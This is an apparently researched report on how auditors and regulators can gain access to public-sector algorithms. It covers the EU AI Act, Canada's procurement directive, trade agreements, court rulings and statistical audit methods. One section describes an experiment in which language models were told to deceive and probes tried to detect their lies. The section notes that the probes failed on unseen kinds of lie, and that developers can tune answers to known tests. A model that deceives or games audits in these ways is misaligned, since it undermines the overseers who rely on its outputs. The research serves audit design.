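Timing further limits the use of Article 74(13). The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 left Article 74 unchanged but postponed the requirements it refers to. Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the technical requirements for listed high-risk uses, including public benefits, apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, an authority has little to assess conformity against. Systems already in use by that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended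 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A fraud model that a city installs in 2027 and does not significantly redesign could therefore run for about three years before an authority could use Article 74(13) against it.

### Rights bodies and confidentiality

Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights have a weaker power. The original Article 77, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024), let them request documentation about listed high-risk systems directly and only required them to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the 2026 amendments, they must request it from the market surveillance authority, which, if necessary, must get it from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

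The change has some advantages. The new wording covers information as well as documentation, requires a machine-readable format and no longer refers only to the listed high-risk uses. A small equality body with no engineers may also benefit from an intermediary. But equality bodies now depend on another authority's speed and priorities. Ireland's human rights and equality commission, IHREC, had asked for revisions that would help such bodies obtain, understand and use the documents promptly, and objected that the amendments were going ahead without an adequate impact assessment.

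If the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law on fundamental rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. The authority must involve the body closely in that testing. Article 77 gives the body no further way to obtain source code. An equality body that wanted the code would have to persuade the market surveillance authority to use Article 74(13), which concerns whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements. A system might meet all of those requirements and still discriminate unlawfully because of how an agency uses it.

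*Article 78*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

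A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this is lopsided, because regulators must meet an undefined standard of strict necessity while a company can obstruct them merely by asserting confidentiality. The first point is persuasive, since a provider can argue for months over what is "strictly necessary" and Article 74 sets no deadline for handing over code. The second goes too far as a reading of the text. Article 78 governs how authorities treat secrets and does not give companies a right to withhold them. It also lists effective inspections and audits among the interests that confidentiality has to protect. It is unclear whether authorities will insist on this in practice.

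If a claimant sues two years after an audit, the authority may have deleted the code it based its finding on. It would be sensible for authorities to record exactly which version they examined and how, so that a court could order the provider to produce that version again.

### When a general-purpose model lies underneath

Many public bodies will use systems that a software firm has built on another company's language model. The national authority can investigate the firm, but the firm may know little about the model. The European Commission's *Article 75* lets the authority send a reasoned request for information about the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The authority can do this if it has made all appropriate efforts and still cannot finish its investigation without that information. The AI Office must supply, within 30 days, any information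 it considers relevant to whether the high-risk system complies.

The deadline is useful, but the AI Office decides what is relevant, and the article does not guarantee the national authority access to code or weights. This fits the wider design of the Act. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, while the public gets a summary of what a model was trained on.

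Since July 2026 the AI Office alone has supervised the providers of most AI systems made by the same company or group as the model they use. The exceptions include systems provided by police and border authorities. The Office has the same access to data and code as a national authority, under the same conditions. It can also appoint independent outside experts and auditors, order a company to keep evidence, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that resists an investigation.

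If an agency bought its eligibility assistant from the maker of the underlying model, the national authority would therefore oversee the agency's use of the assistant, and the AI Office would oversee the company. If the national authority suspected that the company had broken the Act, it could ask the AI Office to investigate and would hear within four months whether the AI Office meant to act, which is a long wait for someone who has lost a benefit.

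### Canada's contract clause

The agency that uses the system has none of these powers, so it needs a contract to get code from its supplier. Canada makes such terms compulsory for federal departments. Before the June 2025 amendments, the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive required departments using proprietary software to obtain and safeguard every released version of its components. The government also had to keep the right to access and test the components when necessary for a specific audit, investigation or court case, and the right to authorise outsiders to review and audit them.

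This approach has two advantages over the European one. An auditor only has to show that a specific audit needs the access, without exhausting other methods first. Because the department holds every released version, an auditor can also test the one that was running on the day of a disputed decision, even if the supplier has since replaced it or gone out of business.

The directive's clause refers to "components" and a right to "access and test" them, so a supplier might argue that a compiled program, which people can't easily read, would satisfy it. With an online service, the supplier may never deliver any component. The duty also falls on the department, so if officials sign a contract without these terms, they have broken the directive, but the supplier owes the auditor nothing. Departments should therefore write "source code and model weights" into the contract rather than rely on the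 directive's wording.

The rule for government-owned code gave broader access. Departments had to release the code to the public unless it processed highly classified or sensitive data or would be exempt under access-to-information law.

### What trade agreements allow

Suppliers sometimes argue that trade law forbids governments to demand code. Three agreements show how far that is true.

| Agreement | Rule | Exceptions that matter to auditors |
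|---|---|---|
| United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), Article 19.16 | A government may not demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software | A regulator or court may require code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure |
| CPTPP, a pact of mostly Pacific countries, Article 14.17 | A similar ban on demanding source code, limited to mass-market software and excluding critical infrastructure | Commercially negotiated contracts may include terms on code |
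| EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, Article 207 | Neither side may require access to source code owned by the other side's people or companies | Courts, administrative tribunals, competition authorities and some online-safety regulators may require it; owners may grant access voluntarily, for instance in public procurement |

Canada's directive follows the USMCA exception almost word for word but adds "audit" to the list. Both allow access only for a "specific" investigation or other listed purpose. A demand for one system's code in one investigation therefore fits the USMCA exception, but a law that made every foreign supplier deposit its code with a regulator before selling anything would be hard to defend. The CPTPP has no such exception for investigations, so a regulator bound by it would have to rely on the limits of the ban or on the agreement's general exceptions.

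However, these bans matter less for public-sector systems than suppliers may suggest. The digital chapters of both the USMCA and the CPTPP exclude government procurement, and the EU–UK agreement allows code access as part of a purchase. A public body can therefore ask for the code in its tender without breaching any of the three. A regulator faces the most difficulty when it seeks code after the sale from a supplier that never agreed to provide it. A European market surveillance authority that made such a request to a British supplier would probably have to rely on the EU–UK agreement's general exceptions, because it is not a court or a competition authority. The last-resort conditions in Article 74(13) would make it easier to show that the demand was necessary.

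### Courts on the institution's duty to check

Courts have been less tolerant of secrecy when it prevents the institution using a system from checking it. The clearest ruling is *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), from the Court of Appeal in England and Wales. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff, where cameras scanned passers-by and compared their faces with a watchlist. He lost in the lower court in 2019 but won the appeal on three of five grounds. The court found that the legal framework left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had not met its duty to consider equality.

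The third of these findings matters most for audits. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, and an expert for Bridges said that nobody could assess bias properly without these details. The court thought this refusal might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police. A public authority cannot delegate its equality duty, so the force had to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was not unacceptably biased by race or sex.

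The force's own figures covered only people whom the software had flagged. As a privacy safeguard, the system deleted everyone else's images almost at once, so nobody could calculate how often it wrongly flagged members of each group. The judges did not find that the software was biased, and they did not order anyone to disclose code. The force and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test the software, which is the kind of verification the court had in mind.

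*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) reached a similar result through American constitutional law. The school district used a statistical model from the software company SAS to rate teachers by how much they had added to pupils' test scores, and it used low ratings as grounds for ending teachers' employment. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the district admitted that teachers could not independently verify their scores.

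Errors were also hard to correct. The district had told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could alter everyone else's score. A federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and let their due process claim go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. The judge said that when an agency bases high-stakes decisions on an algorithm too secret for due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and let the vendor, in this case SAS, keep its secrets. The district settled before trial, later in 2017, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

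This remedy deserves more attention than it gets. The supplier must either let someone check the product or lose the customer, and no court has to decide how much a trade secret is worth. But the remedy depends on people having the money and time to sue, and on a judge willing to stop a programme the agency may have used for years.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) had mostly the opposite outcome. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him as high risk. The court sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that nobody could test the scores' accuracy because the company refused to reveal how it calculated them.

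The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that the scores rested largely on Loomis's answers and public criminal record, both of which he could check for mistakes. That reasoning is incomplete, because someone can confirm every input and still not know whether the program weighs them sensibly. Houston's teachers faced the same difficulty. The court did bar judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any report containing a score to warn judges that the method is secret, that some studies have questioned its treatment of minority offenders, and that the tool needs constant monitoring for accuracy. The court therefore accepted that the tool needed continued checking, but it did not make a check a condition of using the scores. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding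 of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

### An explanation for the person affected

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice offered people something other than code. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated credit check found the customer's finances inadequate. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, for meaningful information about the logic behind it. EU data protection law gives people a right to this information when they are subject to automated decisions, including decisions by public bodies.

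The court held that the company had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that a company might instead show how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. An applicant might learn, for example, that two more years at the same address would have led to approval.

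If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the applicant may see. National law can't rule out disclosure in advance for every case involving a trade secret, as an Austrian provision in effect did. Regulators and judges can therefore see technical material without relying on the AI Act's last-resort test. But this route works one complaint at a time, and an explanation that is accurate for one applicant can't establish whether the program treats everyone lawfully.

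### BOSCO and the public's right to read code

Courts disagree most about whether people outside government may read the code. Spain has gone furthest, in a case about BOSCO, the program that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount meant for vulnerable consumers. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag that the company must follow. The program gives reasons only when it cannot complete the check.

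In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the responsible ministry for the program's specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected as intellectual property. The ministry then handed over two documents, a functional analysis of what the program does and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant.

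Civio said that the program had wrongly refused widows and had required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention. It wanted the code to check for other errors. Two courts turned it down, in 2021 and 2024. They thought the documents adequately showed how the program worked, and that people could challenge a refusal they disagreed with. They also accepted official warnings that an attacker could study the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to reach databases containing people's tax records, disabilities and status as victims of gender violence.

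The Supreme Court reversed these decisions on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright and that disclosure carried some security risk, but held that the lower courts should have weighed both against the public interest. They gave the copyright little weight because the state had written the program to carry out a public task, not to sell it. The security warning applied to any program, so accepting it would have abolished access to public code. The judges added that outside scrutiny can expose flaws early, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The code Civio wanted contained no personal data.

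They also explained that the documents were not enough because a description of BOSCO's functions cannot confirm that each instruction in its code matches the eligibility rules. BOSCO would repeat an error for every applicant in the same position, and applicants who receive no reasons are unlikely to notice it. This argument is convincing for a hand-coded program. A functional analysis and a list of expected responses record what the ministry wanted BOSCO to do, and the widows' cases suggest that it sometimes did something else.

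Civio did not ask to run its own test applications through the program, so the judges were choosing between documents and code, without the intermediate step of testing that Article 74 of the AI Act would require. Tests with a few hundred invented applicants might have exposed the error affecting widows, but they would have been less likely to reveal a mistake in a rare combination of circumstances that nobody thought to test. The code is better evidence of such mistakes.

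The BOSCO judgment holds that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code. This is narrower than Civio's (2025) announcement that the ruling now applies to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The court relied on several features of BOSCO: the state owned the program, the program decided on a social right automatically and without giving reasons, and Spain had no independent authority to check that such software worked properly. A police force that uses a private company's facial recognition could argue that its case differs on most of these points. Because the court relied partly on the lack of an independent authority, the argument for public access may also weaken as regulators gain the power to inspect code, provided that they use it.

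The judgment does not require the code to be published. The judges suggested that the ministry could forbid Civio to distribute the code or use it for other purposes, have it sign an undertaking, or impose a duty of confidentiality. Civio's right is close to conditional code access, except that a private foundation won it through a freedom of information request, with no contract or official appointment as an auditor. Neither *Bridges* nor the Houston case gave outsiders comparable access, but the claimants could succeed without it. In *Bridges*, it was enough to show that the institution's own checks were inadequate, and in the Houston case, it was enough to show that the teachers had no adequate means of challenge. At the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment and seven years after its first request, Civio still did not have the code.

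## What theory and controlled experiments show about access

Whether tests could have replaced access to the code in Spain's BOSCO case depends on what an auditor wants to know. An auditor mostly needs a large number of cases to find out if a program refuses women more often than men, but usually has to see how the program works to be sure that it never refuses an eligible widow. Computer scientists have argued about this for a decade, and some have begun to measure how much each kind of access helps.

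### Three positions on access

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. Even experts overlook errors in source code. The Heartbleed security flaw, which endangered most internet users, went unnoticed for two years in public code, and leading commercial tools for finding such errors missed it too. A program's behaviour can also depend on things outside its code, such as the time of day or the version of other software on the same computer. In machine learning, the code shows how a model learned but not the rule it arrived at. Someone who reads a published program still can't tell whether the institution used it in their case.

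Disclosure may be unnecessary because an institution can prove some facts about a program while keeping it secret. An agency can use a cryptographic commitment to fix its program before it knows who will apply, so that outsiders can detect any later substitution. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the committed program produced a particular decision, without revealing the program. Such methods can establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the agency applied the same rule, fixed in advance, to everyone. But an agency that consistently applied a bad rule would also pass. These methods also offer little to someone auditing a system already in use, because designers have to build them in from the start.

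Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the deployed model. Developers can produce many different models from the same training data, the same training procedure or the same model design, so an auditor who sees only these cannot know how the deployed model behaves. Querying it is the least intrusive way to find out. An auditor can also reuse the same tests after a supplier replaces the model, and can try situations that have not yet occurred. Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, since an auditor cannot tell from the model's outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

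Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, emphasise what auditors miss when they can only query a system. An AI system can receive so many different inputs that auditors must guess which ones matter, and they miss unusual failures. They also cannot test a content filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. With access to a neural network's weights and intermediate calculations, auditors can search systematically for inputs that make it fail, or retrain it slightly to see whether abilities that the developer suppressed come back.

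Casper and colleagues use "white-box" more narrowly than many people do. They reserve it for access to a model's weights and intermediate calculations and the ability to retrain it. They class source code as "outside-the-box", along with documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An agency that hands over a machine-learning system's code but not its weights has therefore not given white-box access in their sense.

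| Authors | Question they start from | Main premise | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroll and colleagues | Did the institution apply one rule, fixed in advance, to everyone? | Reading and testing a finished program are both incomplete | Build the means of proof into the system |
| Cen and Alur | Does the deployed system meet a measurable criterion? | Only the trained model shows how the system behaves | Query access as a minimum, and more where the question requires it |
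| Casper and colleagues | How could the system fail, and why? | Nobody can try enough inputs to find every failure | Access to internals and background material for close scrutiny |

The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. As Cen and Alur say, black-box access can be the minimum an audit needs and still be too little for a rigorous one. Kroll and colleagues also call black-box evaluation the least powerful of the available methods. None of the three groups thinks that reading code is enough.

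Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues about where an auditor should start. Cen and Alur would begin with queries and add access when a specific question requires it, because auditors cannot design a new procedure for every system. Casper and colleagues would match access to the scrutiny the system deserves. An audit office with hundreds of systems to check will probably have to work as Cen and Alur suggest, but its workload is a poor reason to limit access to a system that decides who loses their income.

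Cen and Alur also trust black-box results more than Kroll and colleagues do. They write that such results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", although they list manipulation as a problem for future work. Kroll and colleagues start from the possibility that an institution announces one rule and applies another. Their argument is better, because a test result is evidence about the program that produced it, and the auditor needs some other reason to believe that the same program decides real cases.

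### What queries can establish

Suppose a housing agency's program makes its decisions from 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If an auditor submits two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and gets different answers, those two queries prove that sex affects the outcome in at least one case. This assumes that the program always gives the same answer to the same input. TNO found that this was not true in Nissewaard, so a careful auditor would submit each application several times.

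Proving that the program never makes a mistake would take all 1,048,576 applications, and the number becomes unmanageable once the form includes incomes and dates. Most auditors will instead test a random sample. If n random tests reveal no errors, the highest error rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 tests without an error, the auditor can be fairly confident that the program gets fewer than 0.1% of cases wrong. An agency that handles 500,000 applications a year could still make almost 500 wrong decisions. They might all concern people in the same unusual position, such as widows with a foreign pension. Casper and colleagues state more generally that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the auditor makes additional assumptions.

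Reading the code can justify such assumptions. Kroll and colleagues explain that if an analyst learns from the code that a program treats a whole class of inputs identically, they need to test only one input from that class. If the housing program sorted applicants into 30 such classes, 30 tests, one per class, would cover all of the roughly one million possible applicants. Reading the code helps much less with a random forest like Nissewaard's, which divides people into an enormous number of classes.

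In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is often reasonable for average performance, but not for rare errors in a handwritten program.

Mathematics also limits what analysts can learn from code. A theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953 implies that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a certain way. This limit matters less in practice for eligibility rules, because analysts can often check a particular program, especially if its programmers wrote it to be checked.

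Queries are also poor evidence of why a system behaves as it does. When a system treats two similar people very differently, a programmer may have written a special rule for one of them, the two may fall on either side of a legitimate threshold, or the model may be too sensitive to tiny changes. Kroll and colleagues point out that these explanations are hard to distinguish in a black-box audit. By changing one fact at a time, an auditor can show that a fact mattered for a given applicant. That may be enough for a complaint, but repairing the system will usually require looking inside it.

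### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

The three positions rest mainly on argument. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) provide experimental evidence in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors. They gave each probe a different combination of access, queries and computing power, and measured how well it did the audit.

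A neural network calculates its answer in layers, each of which passes numbers to the next. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind the output, then the internal layers one at a time, starting with the layer closest to the output. The researchers varied computing power by changing the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for trade-offs, such as whether more queries could make up for less access. They knew the right answer in every case, which a real auditor does not, so the method is for planning audits rather than conducting them.

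In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to have a wide range of gaps. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and the model's responses. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3. Deeper access made little difference when there were few queries, or when a large probe had 100.

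A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has the information needed to measure it. Larger probes also helped, by 2 to 10 percentage points, but that probably reflects the experiment's design. A real auditor can calculate the rate of favourable outcomes in each group and subtract one from the other, which takes almost no computing power.

Probes that used only a model's final predictions did no better than chance at detecting whether a developer had misreported the model's answers, however many queries they made. Access to the model's internals helped most.

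This result supports Kroll and colleagues' distrust of an institution's answers about itself. An auditor who lets a supplier run the tests and report the outputs relies on the supplier's honesty, and asking for more outputs of the same kind may not help. American agencies that lack direct access also rely on the supplier's honesty when they follow OMB's advice to give a vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. They would do better to send unannounced queries themselves to the version that handles real cases.

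The classifiers in both tasks were synthetic and had only five inputs each, whereas government models can have dozens of related inputs and records with many missing values. The general pattern for fairness gaps probably applies to them too, because it follows from the definition of a gap, but the exact percentages may not. Many of the published results also come from the best of the 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt should expect to do worse, but a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same access.

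The remaining task used four real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took thousands of existing transcripts in which each model said whether statements were true or false. The model had instructions to answer truthfully in some transcripts and to deceive in others. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

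The probe's score was the probability that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The averages across the four models were:

| Transcripts for training the probe | Text and probabilities only | One internal layer as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer helped slightly more than collecting 30 times as many transcripts. Further layers added 0.01 or less each on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. But results varied considerably between models. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and only Mistral kept yielding more information from deeper layers. A regulator that based an access requirement on tests of one model could easily get it wrong for another.

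The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model contradicting its earlier description of itself or denying knowledge to a user who seemed to have harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, scores for two of the models were about 0.5, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often slightly lowered performance on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model deceives for other reasons.

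Public bodies should therefore be cautious when a supplier claims that its lie detector is 99% accurate. A lie detector also does not check facts, so it could miss mistakes that are not lies. New York's MyCity chatbot, for example, gave a wrong answer about workers' tips, but nothing suggests that it had the right answer and concealed it.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The fairness experiment used at most 100 queries per estimate, which is far too few for most real comparisons. With 50 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is ten percentage points, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor sets an acceptable false-alarm rate beforehand and tries to maximize the chance of detecting a real problem.

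By convention, researchers often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). The standard formula for comparing two rates is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases needed in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Suppose a hardship fund approves 10% of applications from men and 8% from women:

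n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

If the fund approved only 1% and 0.8%, the calculation would be:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0079) / 0.000004 ≈ 35,000

In both examples, the disparate impact ratio is 0.80, meaning that women's approval rate is 0.80 times men's. A ratio below 0.80 for a favourable outcome is a common warning sign. Although the ratio is the same in both examples, the gap is harder to detect at the stricter fund. With 3,200 cases per group, that fund's auditor would have less than one chance in seven of detecting it.

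The size of the smaller group matters most. Even with unlimited records for men, the auditor in the 10% example would need records for about 1,400 women. Comparing more groups raises the number needed, because each comparison can produce a false alarm. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A common remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 20, which would increase the requirement from about 3,200 cases per group to about 6,100.

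Small institutions may never make enough decisions for an auditor to detect a difference in how often a model selects people from different groups. Nissewaard's model selected about 40 of 2,300 recipients a year, or 1.7%. If the recipients fell into two groups of equal size, an auditor using one year's selections would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the model selected one group at least roughly two and a half times as often as the other. An auditor could learn much more by comparing scores, since every recipient had one, but Nissewaard kept scores only for the people it investigated.

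An inconclusive test does not show that a system is fair. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, with enough data to be "statistically significant", but its rules do not specify whether the auditor should presume that a tool complies. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes compliance, an employer benefits from handing over as little data as possible, because a small sample seldom proves a violation. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the employer has to supply enough data to prove that the tool complies. They say the choice depends on context, and a system's impact level would be a sensible basis for making it. At the highest levels, the institution should have to show that any gap between groups is below a stated limit.

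The formula could also help a European regulator explain why testing is insufficient under Article 74(13) of the AI Act. A regulator that needs 35,000 cases per group and can obtain only 5,000 has a specific reason to ask for more access. But source code would not reveal the size of the gap in approval rates between groups either, because those rates depend on who applies as well as on the program.

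For the same reason, an auditor with query access cannot measure how a system affects the people who depend on it by inventing 70,000 applicants. Sending that many queries might be feasible, but the results would describe an imaginary population. The auditor needs data about the people who depend on the system. Invented cases are useful for finding out whether a particular fact changes a decision.

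### Reduced and disguised data

Institutions often remove or alter personal data before sharing it. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) examined how this affects an audit's findings. They used records of about 26,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and survey data on about 222,000 people with low incomes in New York State. They trained models to predict reoffending in the first dataset and public health insurance coverage in the second, and measured racial disparities in the predictions. They then repeated the audits with worse data and compared the results.

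Group totals were still useful for auditing after privacy protection was applied. The researchers gave the auditor only counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, with random noise added through differential privacy, which makes it hard to tell whether any individual is in the data. A lower value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection. With more than 5,000 people, the estimates were reliable even under strong protection (ε = 0.05). With 1,000 people, an ε of about 0.5 or more was unlikely to mislead the auditor.

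A public body could therefore publish such counts routinely, and they can be enough to support a legal claim. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only group totals to compare how a childcare benefit fraud model treated men and women, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination. But an auditor who has only totals can compare only the groups chosen in advance, and cannot investigate why their results differ.

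Individual records offer more flexibility, but small samples were unreliable. In one test, the model was 7 percentage points more likely to label Black people as future reoffenders. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 wrongly suggested that the model disadvantaged White people.

Leaving out some of a model's inputs could also distort the results. The health insurance estimates became unreliable after the researchers removed only two or three of the least important inputs, and the reoffending estimates after five to seven. When the real disparity was large, missing inputs made it look smaller. This happens when auditors run the model on incomplete records, but if the institution supplies the model's original outputs with the records, removing other columns does not change the measured gap. Auditors should therefore ask for the outputs, and for a full list of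 the model's inputs so that they know what is missing.

Gaps in the data can do similar damage if they are more common in one group. The researchers deleted values from the five most important facts, but only for the disadvantaged group. When 1% of those values were missing, an average of 28% of the estimates fell outside the range that complete data had produced. Missing values created an apparent disparity where there had been almost none, and made a large one look smaller.

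Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, performed worst. Consultants and auditing organisations have promoted it as a way to protect privacy, but all four generators that Zaccour and colleagues tested made real disparities look smaller. One of them, PrivBayes, made the groups appear equal regardless of the actual disparity. Even when the researchers created a large disparity by artificially assigning 95% of the positive predictions to the disadvantaged group, the synthetic records did not reproduce all of it. An institution that offers only synthetic data may have good intentions, but an auditor should not conclude from that data that a system treats groups equally.

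Auditors who have individual records but no access to the model or its outputs can try to build a copy of the model. This worked in the experiments, but the auditor had to use part of the data to train the copy, so the reoffending audit needed about 160% more data to be similarly reliable. The simulated auditor also knew the institution's model type and training setup. Few outsiders will know that much about a government system, and Zaccour and colleagues warn that a copy based on poorer information is highly likely to mislead.

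*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a shorter summary of the research, advises taking a worrying disparity seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to hide disparities. This is good advice when the data are synthetic or model inputs are missing, but it is less safe when the sample is small or one group has more missing values, since their experiments show that either can make a disparity appear where none exists. Before accusing an institution of discrimination, an auditor should compare how complete the records are for each group. An institution that disputes the finding can settle the matter by supplying the missing data.

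## Tests that query the system from outside

Auditors who can't get reliable records about real people can still test a system with their own cases if someone lets them run it. These black-box tests work best when nobody can dispute the right answer. Face recognition suits them well because testers who took the photographs know whether any two show the same person.

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. In a police search, it compares a photograph of an unknown person with a gallery of stored photographs and returns the most similar faces as candidates. The supplier decides how the program calculates the score. Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition* that the system's owner sets the threshold. The owner can change it without editing the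 code.

### How to run a test

The auditor starts by choosing a claim specific enough for a test to disprove. "The software is unbiased" is too vague. A better claim is that when police search for someone who is not in the gallery, the program returns a false candidate equally often for women and men. It also concerns the error that does the most harm to individuals, since a false candidate is an innocent person whom police may investigate.

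Next, the auditor needs inputs with known answers. They search for people who are in the gallery to measure missed matches, and for people who are not in it to measure false matches. The labels have to be right, because if one person appears in the gallery under two names, a correct match will look like a mistake.

The auditor then varies one attribute at a time. This is easy on a benefits form but not with a photograph of a face, so testers compare groups of people photographed under the same conditions. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that missed matches increase when photographs of dark-skinned people are under-exposed and when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or short people. If a tester photographed each group in a different room, differences in the results might come from the lighting.

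Before looking at any results, the auditor fixes the software version, the threshold, the gallery and the number of candidates. The threshold should be the one the institution uses. The auditor can then count two kinds of result for each group:

hit rate = searches that return the right person / searches for people in the gallery

false alarm rate = searches that return anyone above the threshold / searches for people not in the gallery

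Each rate needs a margin of error that reflects the number of people tested as well as the number of photographs. For example, ten photographs of one woman whose face resembles many others do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence about women.

### How NIST tests software without its code

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has tested commercial face recognition in this way for years. Under NIST's participation agreement, developers send their programs as pre-compiled software libraries, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read. Grother, of NIST, describes the tests as black-box and protective of intellectual property. The tests are free and open to developers from any country. NIST does not release the test photographs, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for them.

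NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes how NIST tests searches. The gallery has 727,975 photographs of about 350,000 people, taken at border crossings. NIST searches it with 858,098 better-quality photographs from visa-style applications. It divides people into eight groups by sex and region of birth, because its records contain country of birth but not ethnicity. NIST uses the same threshold for every search with a given program.

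NIST highlights one example in which the false alarm rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women, and another in which the rate for West African women is about 19 times that for East European women. But it also points to a result in which no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women, so a buyer who chooses carefully can get a system with much smaller differences.

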